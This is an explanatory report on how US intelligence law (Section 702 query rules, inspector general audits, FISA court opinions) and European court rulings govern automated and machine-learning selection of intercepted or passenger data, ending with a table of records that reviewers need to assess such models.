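ODNI's ethics page now uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to use this name for all AI but did not change the legal definition. The page lists the same four documents as before, now with "SI" in their titles: the ethics framework, the principles, the 2024 governance framework and the interim guidance.

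The list shows no sign of new requirements. It includes the governance framework that President Trump rescinded in June, now renamed. Listing the framework on a website cannot bring it back into force, but could easily mislead an employee or reviewer looking for the current rules.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ODNI's 2020 principles and framework | Still in use as guidance, and Congress requires ODNI's policies to be consistent with them |
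| White House framework of 2024, with its memorandum | Rescinded in June 2026, though the framework is still on ODNI's page |
| ODNI's Directive 505 | Probably in force, but missing the limits it took from the 2024 framework |
| Interim guidance on foundation models | Unclear, though the rules it interprets still apply |
| White House memorandum of June 2026 | In force, with no detailed policy public |

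### Who checks that agencies comply?

Inspectors general have examined how agencies manage AI, but apparently not how often particular models are wrong. The inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department finished a joint study in October 2022. The study, DoD OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is classified, but the NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) briefly summarizes it. The evaluators found that the NSA needed to improve its inventory of AI and its requirements for documenting AI tools. They made two recommendations to the NSA and one to the Defense Department.

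By then ODNI's questions on versions and documentation were more than two years old, so guidance alone had not produced complete records at the NSA. The summary gives no numbers, so the gaps might have involved a few minor tools or most of the agency's models.

In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) complained that the NSA had released neither the joint evaluation nor its own studies of AI, even in redacted form, despite the agencies' promises of transparency. The DoD OIG website now points to a copy of the evaluation in its freedom-of-information reading room, so some version of it is apparently available.

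The NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) summarizes a later audit even more briefly. It describes the agency's governance of AI as "still evolving" and notes that the agency could strengthen its oversight. The NSA agreed with the recommendations, but the summary does not list them.

Congress had ordered this audit and similar ones at other agencies. Inspectors had two different tasks, checking whether agencies followed the 2020 principles and identifying barriers to faster adoption. Auditors from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General praised the FBI's ethics council and inventory but urged the Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office to look for more uses of AI. The auditors interviewed officials and read policies, which would not reveal a model's false-alarm rate.

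Those auditors did find that vendors may build AI into ordinary software without disclosing it, which is a serious obstacle to any inventory. The FBI cannot be certain whether a product contains AI unless it receives a list of the software's components, which vendors rarely supply. If an agency does not know that a model exists, neither its ethics council nor an outside inspector will review it. The June 2026 memorandum uses contracts to stop vendors from disabling or altering systems without permission, but does not explicitly require them to disclose training data or hidden components.

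Inspectors general can recommend changes but cannot impose them. In March 2025 the NSA had 228 open recommendations from its inspector general, the oldest from 2011. The office still had an acting head more than two years after Robert Storch, its last permanent head, left for the Defense Department. President Trump dismissed Storch and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025.

The House and Senate intelligence committees have stronger powers. They write the laws and help set the budgets, and agencies must keep them informed. But the committees depend heavily on what agencies report. Congress required the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration to report on their AI work by June 2023, and neither had done so as of September 2024, according to DOJ OIG. The auditors also examined 15 provisions and found that agencies could not complete ten of them until ODNI acted.

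The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would be the most natural outside reviewer. It has five seats and must check that counter-terrorism programmes protect privacy and civil liberties. It had begun to study AI, and heard Miranda Bogen's evidence on it in 2024. But the board can only advise, and its remit centres on terrorism, so it might have no authority over a model that searches only for foreign spies.

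In January 2025 President Trump removed the Board's three Democratic members, leaving one member, two short of a quorum. Two of the removed members sued, and a federal judge ruled in their favour in May 2025, but the government appealed. Without a quorum, the Board cannot formally adopt findings or recommendations, and its 2026 report on Section 702 came from its staff.

### Binding rules or flexible guidance?

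The agencies argue for flexible guidance because the technology changes quickly and its uses vary. ODNI's *Ethical AI, Essential for the IC* explains that data scientists and privacy officers wrote the 2020 framework together, and calls it a "living document" that the office means to expand and refine. The Trump administration adds that rules can slow adoption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the June memorandum as a way to give staff the most advanced systems while ensuring responsible use.

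The worry about delay has some basis. The DOJ OIG auditors thought changing rules could leave projects waiting for the FBI's ethics council. But missing rules can also cause delay. The Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office told the same auditors that it had no plans for more AI tools until it received further guidance.

In July 2026 the ODNI framework was still Version 1.0, dated June 2020, despite the claim that it is a living document. Over those six years, agencies had gone from training their own small models to using commercial language models, and ODNI had responded in separate documents.

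Critics such as EPIC want stronger regulation from outside the agencies. Some people who have worked inside now support part of their case. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, defends the June memorandum's approach, in which agencies test systems themselves and commanders answer for the results. But he also wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and to fund independent evaluation. Horowitz argues that accountability through the chain of command works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks, and he doubts that many in Washington trust the current White House to do so.

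Flexibility makes most sense for performance standards. A false-alarm rate that is excellent for a spam filter may be far too high for a search of 55 million phones, so no single legal limit would suit both. The case for optional record-keeping is much weaker. Whatever a model is for, an agency can record which version was running, what data it was trained on and how it performed in tests, and can show those records to an inspector with the right clearance.

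## Does running a model over collected data count as a search?

US law requires some record-keeping, but for searches rather than for models. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, an agency must justify each "query" of the data it has collected and log those that look for Americans. A model that selects messages without running a query leaves none of these records.

### The records a query leaves

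When a foreign target writes to an American, the agency collects that message too. The main protection for the American comes later, when an analyst searches the stored data. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702*, which the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published on 2 April 2026, sets out the three-part standard for every query. The analyst must intend to find foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the query will find some, and word the query so that it doesn't needlessly return anything else.

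Before searching collected data for information about an American, an FBI analyst has to write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. Afterwards, an FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer each check the record.

These records produce the statistics that Congress debates. The FBI used 119,383 terms identifying Americans in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together reported 7,845 in 2024. Adding the FBI's figure for that year gives the roughly 13,000 known searches that Goitein cited. Justice Department auditors found that 98.66 per cent of the FBI's queries for Americans complied with the rules in the year to April 2025, but they could audit only what the FBI had identified as a query. If a tool retrieves an American's messages without recording a query, the count is too low and the compliance rate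 omits that retrieval.

Tying the safeguards to queries may also discourage people from running them. The Justice Department told PCLOB's staff of anecdotal evidence that some FBI employees read through the raw data instead of running queries. The staff worried that this was inefficient. It may also be worse for privacy, because someone looking for one message this way will read many others.

### How the law defines a query

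In 2018 Congress defined a query as using at least one "term" to pull "unminimized" contents or noncontents out of the communications collected under Section 702, and the agencies copied that definition into their procedures. Contents are what people said or wrote, and noncontents are details such as phone numbers and times. "Unminimized" data has not yet gone through minimisation, the rules that limit how agencies keep, use and share information about Americans.

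A term can be a keyword or an identifier. A query is a "US-person query" if at least one of its terms is reasonably likely to identify a specific American person or company. The logs and the FBI's advance approvals apply mainly to US-person queries, so an automated selection can fall outside them if it isn't a query or if it is a query that contains no American's identifier.

In 2023 the NSA excluded "processing" from its definition of a query, although the statute contains no such exception. A Texas Law Review note, *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, traces the change. Processing includes any machine-initiated action to identify, curate, label or organise the data. It does not include showing information to a person, or using information for an investigation or analysis without a person looking at it.

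The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court nevertheless approved the change. It reasoned that retrieval is the core of a query, and that privacy suffers only when someone inspects information or the agency uses it. The judges did not exempt machines altogether and worried, for example, about an algorithm that put an American on a no-fly list with no human involvement. In 2024 they approved a CIA system that mines data as it arrives, because the system returns nothing until an analyst enters a query and chooses to include it. The Texas note suggests that both agencies' tools probably resemble search engines built on language models, but this is an inference from heavily redacted opinions.

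### Four cases

| Action | Is it a query? | Is it a US-person query? |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst types a phone number | Yes | Yes, if the number is likely to identify an American |
| An analyst filters earlier results to show one person's messages | Yes, on the Justice Department's 2025 reasoning | Yes, if that person is American |
| A model scores every stored message | Not while the scores stay in the system; arguable once an analyst sees results | Almost never |
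| An analyst asks a language model a question | Almost certainly | Only if the wording identifies an American |

Even a search for a typed phone number can return Americans' messages without being counted as a US-person query. If the number belongs to a foreigner in Karachi, the search must meet the three-part standard but is left out of the count, no matter how many of the resulting messages Americans wrote.

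In February 2025, Justice Department reviewers decided that each use of a filter in one of the FBI's main systems was a separate query, because it retrieved raw data using a person's account as a search term. The "participants filter", available from 2014, let analysts pick a person from a list of those in contact with surveillance targets and read that person's messages. For a decade, the FBI treated this as sorting results the analyst already had rather than as a new search. The reviewers questioned that view in August 2024. The FBI switched the filter off, rebuilt it so that each use prompts the analyst for a justification and leaves a record, and switched it on again.

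Nobody can now reconstruct how often analysts used the old version. PCLOB's staff thought the risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the filtered messages nearly always lay within the results of the first query. The analyst could therefore already read nearly all of them. But an analyst who takes 3,000 messages and picks out the 40 from one American has singled out that American, which is what the rules on US-person queries are meant to control. The Justice Department found no evidence that anyone had used the filter for improper searches of this kind, but the lack of records limited what it could find.

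For the third case, suppose the NSA runs a model every night over 50 million stored messages and scores each for how likely it is to concern weapons smuggling. Labelling data in this way fits the NSA's definition of processing, but showing an analyst the 500 highest-scoring messages goes beyond it. The court's emphasis on retrieval suggests that this should count as a query, but the agency could reply that a threshold of 0.85 is neither a keyword nor an identifier, so nobody has used a "term". Even if the agency lost that argument and Americans had written 60 of the 500 messages, the annual count of US-person queries would not change, because nothing in the model's settings identifies an American.

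The three-part standard also fits a model badly. An analyst who types in a name can justify the search with a fact about that person. The obvious justification for a model's list of people is the model's precision in tests, which is not a fact about anyone on the list.

To let a language model search by meaning, software first converts each stored message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then converts the analyst's question the same way and returns the messages whose numbers are closest. Creating the stored messages' embeddings is probably processing, but comparing them with a question to retrieve messages is part of a query.

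An analyst might ask, "Which American firms has this buyer approached about gyroscopes?" The answer will name firms even though the question doesn't. The analyst could also ask about "the only gyroscope factory in Tulsa", which identifies one American company as surely as its name would. Software that looks for names and phone numbers in a question would probably treat neither as a US-person query.

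The model may then write further searches, as Faiza Patel pointed out in Just Security. One question could lead it to run 30 searches, some using the names of American firms it found in the first results. Under the Justice Department's reasoning about the participants filter, each search that used such a name would be a separate query containing an American's identifier, and at the FBI each would need approval before it ran. An agency that logged only the analyst's opening question would make the same mistake again, because the model's own searches would go unrecorded.

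### The secret opinion of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court issued a still-secret opinion about filters. Press reports have outlined it, and the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) summarises them. The Brennan Center is an advocacy group that wants agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. According to its summary, the FBI had been using another filter, similar to the one it switched off in 2025, without following the rules Congress enacted in 2024. The NSA and the CIA reportedly used similar tools.

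The court objected that the filters let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, written justifications or records, according to a WIRED report relayed in VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026). As before, these uses presumably went uncounted because the software did not register them as queries. In a letter urging colleagues to read a classified account of the findings, Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator and longtime critic of the programme, called them "serious abuses".

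The court still approved another year of surveillance. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the court also ordered the agencies to change the filters, but in April the Brennan Center described the violations as continuing. The government's legal position is known only indirectly. The Brennan Center wrote that the FBI had used the newer filter "seemingly with DOJ's blessing", which suggests that the department's lawyers either didn't consider this a query or thought it complied with the rules.

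The government has not released the opinion. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for it by 15 May, and a 180-day statutory deadline passed on 13 September (Baratta, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, 2026). Laperruque accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct (*Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, 2026). EPIC has sued for the text. Until it is released, outsiders can't tell whether the court was concerned with simple menus like the participants filter or with anything that uses machine learning.

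PCLOB's staff report came out 16 days after the opinion, but it analyses the procedures the court approved in 2025. Its finding that the agencies' compliance is high therefore does not address the court's objections. If the press reports are right, all the published counts for 2025 are too low by an unknown amount.

The staff also describe software that could help reviewers by monitoring the FBI's compliance almost in real time. Congress had ordered a study of the software, and ODNI concluded in May 2025 that the bureau lacked the resources to install it within a year.

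### Does it matter if only a machine reads a message?

The case for applying lighter rules to processing is that it can reduce how many private messages analysts read. If a search for "shipment" returns 4,000 messages, many of them about birthday presents, and a model that uses context returns only 150, the analyst reads 3,850 fewer messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted a version of this argument in 2023, finding that processing intrudes much less than human review and may improve privacy. It noted that an NSA system that automatically creates smaller datasets from a larger pool makes analysts' searches less likely to involve Americans' information.

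*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* builds a general test on this idea, drawing on the legal scholar Orin Kerr. On this view, information that stays inside an automated system is unobservable and harms nobody's privacy. The law should apply when the information leaves the system, which happens when a person sees it or when the machine does something with visible effects, such as adding a name to a no-fly list. An agency could therefore score 50 million messages without special scrutiny, but would need that scrutiny to show an analyst the top 500.

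The saving is real only if analysts don't start asking more questions now that it is easier. If they asked 30 times as many, and each returned 150 messages, they would read 4,500. The test also covers only privacy, but a reviewer must check what the model missed too. An oversight body needs a record of scoring even if scoring is not a search.

The Texas note also concludes that the rules effectively bar AI from running queries on its own, because each query needs a factual justification before anyone looks at the data, and current systems can't supply one. The technical claim is weak, because a current language model can draft a plausible justification from an analyst's case notes in seconds. The stronger obstacle is legal, since the procedures require the person conducting the query to have the purpose and the factual basis.

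US courts have also disagreed about whether a query is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court held that querying Section 702 data for information about an American is a separate event that must itself be reasonable. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected this in 2024, holding that the safeguards of the programme as a whole make such queries reasonable. The Texas note agrees with the surveillance court, because messages collected from foreign targets reveal a much smaller part of an American's life than a seized phone does. That is probably true of any single message, but a language model can combine thousands of them and interpret slang and allusions, so the messages may reveal more than they once did.

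### Retention and masking

Patel argues that language models also weaken minimisation. Agencies must normally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official determines in writing that it serves an authorised intelligence need. The rule has worked partly because people had to read the material and write the justifications. An official who spent five minutes on each could complete 96 in an eight-hour day, while a model could draft thousands. Analysts might also keep more material in the hope that a model will later find a connection in it.

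Masking has a similar weakness. Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and a reader who wants the name must make a formal request, which the agency logs. If one report describes USP1 as a director of a Houston drilling company and another places USP1 at a conference in Baku in May, a model may infer the name without a logged request. A determined analyst could do the same, but only for a few people at a time.

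Patel's Just Security article shows that the rules depend on how slowly people work, but it gives no example of an agency using a model in either way, so it does not show that anyone has exploited this. Readers cannot check for themselves, because any court analysis of AI under Section 702 is classified.

Rules that apply to results rather than search terms may suit models better, and the NSA already follows one such rule. It checks foreigners who apply to travel to the United States against the raw data, looking for links to terrorism or drug trafficking. These checks are not US-person queries, because the search terms identify foreigners. But the NSA may generally pass on information about an American from the results only if it is significant foreign intelligence and necessary to protect against those threats. A similar limit would protect the 60 Americans in the smuggling example, although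 a reviewer would still need a log to know about them.

### Section 702 after its lapse

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), but surveillance continues under existing court orders until they run out. The query rules and court supervision still apply to that surveillance. The March order is not public, but the Brennan Center calculates that it allows collection until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

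Congress had not renewed Section 702 of FISA by 4 December, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters want to renew it before the new Congress takes office, and Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) described a plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill. The supporters include the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter against the plan from 27 groups, which expect a better chance of reform in the next Congress.

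In June two Republican committee chairs suggested an executive order as another way to fill any gap. Surveillance under an executive order could have much weaker rules on searches. According to Patel, when the FBI searches for Americans in data collected under Executive Order 12333, it only has to have a "valid purpose" and comply with general law, and no court reviews the procedures.

No enacted law appears to address AI in Section 702 surveillance. Patel wrote in July that Congress had not dealt with it, and the 2024 reforms concern the FBI's queries, not models. The main proposals do not deal with it directly either. H.R. 8035 would extend the old law unchanged, and S. 3893 would require a warrant for searches that use terms identifying Americans. If Congress kept the present definition of a query, a warrant requirement would apply when an analyst typed an American's name, but probably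 not when a model put the same American's messages at the top of a list.

Patel supports a broader bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, but thinks lawmakers must also write rules for language models. At a minimum, she wants agencies to disclose how their models are trained and how they perform, and to show that the limits on queries, retention and masking still work when analysts use the models.

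## What have European courts required of automated selection?

European courts have set conditions for automated selection since 2017, while Congress has yet to write rules for models in Section 702 surveillance. Most of these conditions come from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in Luxembourg, which interprets EU law. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights to 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. Neither court appears to have ruled on a machine-learning model that an intelligence agency runs over its own intercepted data, so a reviewer has to work from cases about air passengers, phone companies, search terms and police databases.

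### Booking records sent to Canada

In 2014 the EU and Canada signed an agreement under which airlines would send Canadian officials the booking record of everyone flying from the EU to Canada. These passenger name records include itineraries, contact details and payment information. Before each plane landed, software would compare the records with other databases and with "pre-established models and criteria", in effect descriptions of suspicious travel. The European Parliament asked the CJEU whether the agreement complied with EU law.

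In its *Opinion of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 26 July 2017* (2017), usually called Opinion 1/15, the CJEU accepted the screening of all passengers flying to Canada, because people could evade a system that left out certain groups or countries of origin. Because automated analysis of unverified data always produces some errors, the court required the models and criteria to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory. The results should point to people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious cross-border crime. According to Mondaq, Canada could compare passenger records only with databases that it used to fight those offences. An official also had to check each positive result before anyone acted against the passenger.

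The judges wanted joint reviews of the agreement to use statistics and international research to check whether the models were reliable and up to date. A reviewer would therefore need test results as well as the list of criteria. The opinion sets no maximum error rate.

### Everyone's phone and internet records

French law lets the intelligence services make phone and internet companies run software over their customers' traffic and location data to detect possible terrorists. Traffic data shows who communicated with whom, when and how. The French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and others challenged the law, and the CJEU ruled in October 2020. Because the software examines the data of everyone on the network, the judges considered the interference with privacy particularly serious. They allowed this analysis only while a country faces a serious threat to national security that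 is genuine and either present or foreseeable, and only for as long as strictly necessary.

The CJEU also required that a court, or an independent body with binding powers, be able to review the decision to use the software. This reviewer must verify that the threat exists and that the authorities are following the conditions. The judges repeated their demand for specific, reliable and non-discriminatory models, and ruled out models based only on sensitive data such as religion. The authorities must re-examine the models and databases regularly. A person must re-examine each positive result before the state does anything that harms the individual, such as tracking their phone in real time.

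Under the threat condition, a state may take measures for national security that it may not take against ordinary crime. According to a legal assessment from the German Bundestag (2021), the same limits apply to automated analysis of people's communications, so states could not use it permanently to detect crimes, even the distribution of child abuse images.

### Search terms in bulk interception

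In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), campaign groups and journalists challenged GCHQ's bulk interception after the Snowden leaks. GCHQ collected traffic from internet cables, used selectors to pick out part of it and let analysts read some of the results. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state may intercept in bulk, but that Britain's rules had breached the right to privacy.

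The European Court of Human Rights identified three main failings in Britain's interception regime. A minister had authorised the interception without approval from anyone independent of government. Warrant applications had not stated the categories of selectors that GCHQ would use. Staff could search using selectors tied to an individual, such as an email address, without prior internal authorisation. The court wanted someone to verify the justification for each such selector separately and objectively before its use. Britain's later checks on selectors did not make up for this.

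Some of the judges thought internal authorisation too weak and argued, in a separate opinion published with the European Court of Human Rights judgment, for prior judicial authorisation of selectors tied to identifiable people. By then the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 had replaced the rules at issue and introduced approval by a Judicial Commissioner.

This ruling is not easy to apply to a model's score. A category of selector such as "phone numbers of suspected arms dealers" gives a judge some idea of whom the agency will select, but "phones scoring above 0.85" gives almost none. By analogy, an agency could describe in its application what the model is meant to detect, the data it was trained on and the score threshold, but the judgment does not require this.

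The ruling applies more clearly when an analyst uses a phone number from the model's list as a selector. Someone must verify the justification before the analyst uses it. If the justification is that the phone scored 0.87, that person needs to know how often such scores have been right.

### The bar on self-learning criteria

Under an EU directive of 2016, each member state has a passenger information unit that receives the booking records for all flights between that country and non-EU countries. Software compares the records with databases and preset criteria. If it finds a match, an official reviews it and decides whether to pass the passenger's details to the police or another authority. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights group, challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive.

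The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly. The units may check passengers only against databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have flagged. They may not mine the wider databases of intelligence agencies, which could produce a detailed profile of someone merely because they had booked a flight.

The criteria must also be "pre-determined". According to the judges, this rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review" the assessment process, the criteria or the weight of each criterion. Under this judgment, for example, a passenger information unit could not use a system that gave cash payments more weight, without human review, because officials had often confirmed matches for people who paid in cash.

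The judges' second reason was that nobody may be able to understand why an opaque AI program picked out a particular passenger. An official then can't properly review the match, and a supervisor can't check whether the processing was lawful. The passenger may also be unable to challenge the result in court, especially by arguing that it was discriminatory.

According to a European Commission document cited in the judgment, officials who reviewed the people the software identified in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six were wrong matches.

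This is better than the roughly 10 per cent precision that SKYNET would have had with 1,000 couriers, but the two figures aren't really comparable. The European figure combines matches against databases with matches against criteria, so it doesn't measure how well the criteria worked alone. It is also a rejection rate, so it depends on the officials as well as the software. An official who forwarded a name had decided only that the person deserved further examination. The judges acknowledged that the system could also miss people, but gave no figure for how often it did.

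So many wrong matches did not make the system unlawful. The judges noted that it had found some passengers who posed a risk, but held that its suitability "essentially depends" on the human check. They therefore set detailed conditions for that check:

- The unit must give its officials clear, objective criteria for judging a match.
- Officials must look for discriminatory results as well as mistaken ones, and must not pass on a name unless the review supports a reasonable suspicion.
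- If an official and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the official's conclusion.
- The unit must document all the processing, including the human review.

The judgment also requires that the unit's data protection officer be able to see the criteria and the databases, and it allows the national supervisory authority to inspect them. A court hearing a passenger's case must be able to examine how the programs work. The passenger need not learn the exact criteria at first, but must understand enough about how they work to decide whether to sue. If the case reaches court, the passenger too must be able to examine the grounds and evidence, except where state security is at risk.

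The discrimination rule may be the hardest to check. Even a neutrally worded criterion is unlawful if it puts people of a certain ethnic origin or religion at a particular disadvantage. But the directive bars the units from processing booking data that reveals those characteristics, so a reviewer may have no direct way to compare error rates between groups.

### German police databases

In February 2023, Germany's highest court ruled on state laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let each state's police link their databases and search them together. Hamburg had never used its law. Hesse's police used software from the American company Palantir in about 14,000 cases a year, and 2,099 people had access to it. The data covered witnesses, victims and people who had reported crimes or been in traffic accidents. An official from Hesse's interior ministry argued that nobody in the case files was "uninvolved"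 in the police sense.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in *Automated data analysis* (2023) that such analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data it uses. This interference is separate from that caused by the original collection, because linking data can produce new knowledge about a person and come close to a full profile. By contrast, the American surveillance court saw the main harm as occurring when someone inspects information or an agency uses it. The two positions differ less in practice, since the German court accepted that processing intrudes less if it takes seconds and leads to no police action against people who don't match.

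The German judges considered the intrusion more serious the more data the police can use, the more freely they can search it and the harder the software is to scrutinise. Searches for statistical oddities, which start from no known suspect or event, are especially intrusive, as are systems that rate how dangerous a person is. Self-learning systems can be particularly intrusive because they may refine or create suspect profiles and depart from what their programmers wrote. The police may use them only with special procedural safeguards.

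The police may normally use seriously intrusive analysis only when specific facts point to a danger to something as important as life or liberty. If a state wants to allow analysis earlier, its parliament must limit the data and methods in the statute itself and explicitly rule out self-learning systems. Neither Hamburg nor Hesse had done so. The judges struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep using its own, under strict conditions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

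Hamburg had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" in its law, partly to signal that it didn't intend to use self-learning software, but this did not satisfy the Federal Constitutional Court. According to the court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the judges assessed what the laws allowed, even where the technology did not yet exist. A reviewer who finds that an agency runs only simple searches must still check whether its rules would let it install a learning model later.

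The court also wanted a written justification in each case for the datasets that the police analyse, and allowed overseers to check a random sample. Authorities must document and publish the general rules they apply, because people who don't know that software has analysed their data can't challenge it in court. For complex software, the state may also have to monitor performance over time, but the judges left the details open.

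*Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wide variety of federal and state laws passed since the ruling, two of which already face constitutional complaints.

### Would a frozen, documented model be lawful?

Suppose a passenger information unit trains a model on past cases, tests it and then fixes its settings. The unit documents the training data and the version, and changes nothing until officials have approved a replacement. The CJEU's 2022 judgment doesn't directly address such a model and can plausibly be read in two ways.

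On the narrower reading, the unit may use the model because the ban covers systems that can change their own criteria "without human intervention or review", and this one can't. The judgment also requires units to review their criteria regularly and use experience to reduce wrong matches. Training a new version on past mistakes and having officials approve it arguably meets that requirement.

The wider reading rests on the judges' second reason, opacity. A frozen model gives repeatable results but is no easier to understand. The judgment also requires criteria that take account of circumstances both for and against suspicion, and these may be impossible to find among thousands of numerical settings. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, treats the passage as a limit on using self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria, which could also cover the training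 stage. Some legal scholars consider the judgment in effect a ban on machine learning in passenger screening.

| System | Narrower reading | Wider reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rule written by an official | Allowed | Allowed |
| Short decision tree learned from data, then read and approved by officials | Allowed | Probably allowed, unless the ban covers training |
| Frozen random forest like SKYNET's, with many trees | Allowed if it meets the other conditions | Probably barred |
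| Model that updates itself from officials' decisions | Barred | Barred |

The narrower reading fits the wording of the ban better. But a frozen model must also meet the judgment's other conditions, and documentation alone may not be enough. An official can check a match against other evidence without knowing why the model produced it, but it is much harder to explain to a passenger or a court how a model with no readable criteria works.

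Later rulings only partly settle the matter. In 2023 the German court cited the CJEU's passage on opacity, but it required safeguards for self-learning systems rather than banning them in all police work. It also said that even rigidly programmed software can be largely beyond scrutiny. Freezing a model so that it stops learning therefore wouldn't resolve the German court's concern, though a national court can't decide what the EU directive means.

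In a case about a French authority's automated processing of internet users' data to enforce copyright, the CJEU (2024) required an independent third party to check at regular intervals whether the system was secure, effective and reliable. The case did not involve machine learning or intelligence work, but the ruling is the CJEU's clearest statement that an outsider should test the system itself. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit-scoring case, the CJEU held that a company must explain intelligibly how it used a person's data to reach a score, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. Neither ruling bans learned models that nobody can explain, but both make such models harder to defend.

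The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, argues for a stricter result in the new case about Hesse's law. In its 2026 submission, it contends that current language models are incompatible with the constitutional requirements because of their error rates and because their results are hard to reproduce and trace. Reproducibility seems the weakest of these points, because an agency can repeat most results by storing the model version, the input and the settings. Tracing why the model gave a particular answer is much harder.

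### How far do these rulings reach?

None of the CJEU's passenger-data cases concerns foreign intelligence. A passenger information unit searches records in a standard format for people linked to terrorism or serious crime that has some connection to air travel. An agency like GCHQ may search foreign communications for spies, weapons programmes or people it can't yet name, so it could reasonably argue that criteria fixed in advance suit its work less well.

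EU law also covers national security only in part. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, but the CJEU applies EU privacy law when a state makes a private company process or hand over data. In the companion ruling to La Quadrature du Net's case, the court held that states may not make providers transmit everyone's traffic and location data to intelligence agencies (Fortune, 2020). Those rulings generally do not apply if an agency taps a cable itself without placing a duty on a provider.

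| Situation | CJEU's rulings | European Convention on Human Rights |
|---|---|---|
| An EU passenger unit screens bookings | Apply | Applies |
| An EU state makes a phone company run a model over its customers' data | Apply | Applies |
| An EU state's agency runs a model over data it intercepted itself | Generally do not apply | Applies |
| A British agency runs a model today | Do not bind it | Applies |

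The Convention therefore matters most for an agency's own models. It does not bind the NSA, but it can protect people abroad. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that two people living outside Britain could rely on the Convention when British agencies intercepted and searched their communications in Britain.

In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2020) ruled directly on intelligence oversight, holding that overseers of the foreign intelligence service must be independent, with their own budget and all the powers they need for effective oversight. The service also may not obstruct them by invoking the "third party rule", under which an agency keeps a foreign partner's information from others. The 2023 police ruling cites this judgment when it discusses algorithms that are difficult to scrutinise.

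In another decision that November, the Federal Constitutional Court (2020) limited the extended use of a shared counter-terrorism database for intelligence analysis. Each use must be necessary to investigate a specific action or group that warrants surveillance. A SKYNET-style search for anyone who behaves like a courier would probably be hard to justify under that test. But the German think tank interface points out that the 2023 police ruling does not apply directly to intelligence services, and it urges lawmakers to write rules for their automated analysis.

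Europe's two main legal instruments on AI mostly do not cover intelligence agencies. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company runs them. Police analysis tools have no such exemption. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, argues that these tools usually count as high-risk under the Act, which brings duties on documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. If the police and an intelligence service used the same system, the police would have to comply with the Act, and the developer should not be able to treat the whole product as exempt, because its use would not be exclusively for national security.

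The Council of Europe, to which the Strasbourg court belongs, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Those activities must still comply with international human rights law, so the exemption does not release an agency from the conditions set in *Big Brother Watch*.

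## What records does a reviewer need to assess a model?

European courts have required that a person check each match and that the model be re-examined regularly. An outsider can confirm that this was done only if someone kept a written record.

### Which record answers which question?

| A reviewer's question | Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| What is the model for? | Purpose statement | The task, its legal basis, forbidden uses and the alternatives the agency considered |
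| What data shaped it? | Data provenance record | The source, dates and authorisation of each dataset, who labelled the examples, and when the agency must delete the data |
| What can it do, and where does it fail? | Model card | A short summary of purpose, data, test results and limits |
| How did the agency test it? | Test report | The counts behind each error rate, the threshold, and the origin of the test cases |
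| Which version made this selection, and who changed the threshold? | Version and parameter log | The date of every change to the model or its settings, who made it and why |
| What happened to the person selected? | Decision log | The score, the records an analyst opened, the decision and any action |
| What has gone wrong? | Incident report | The error, the people it affected and what the agency changed afterwards |

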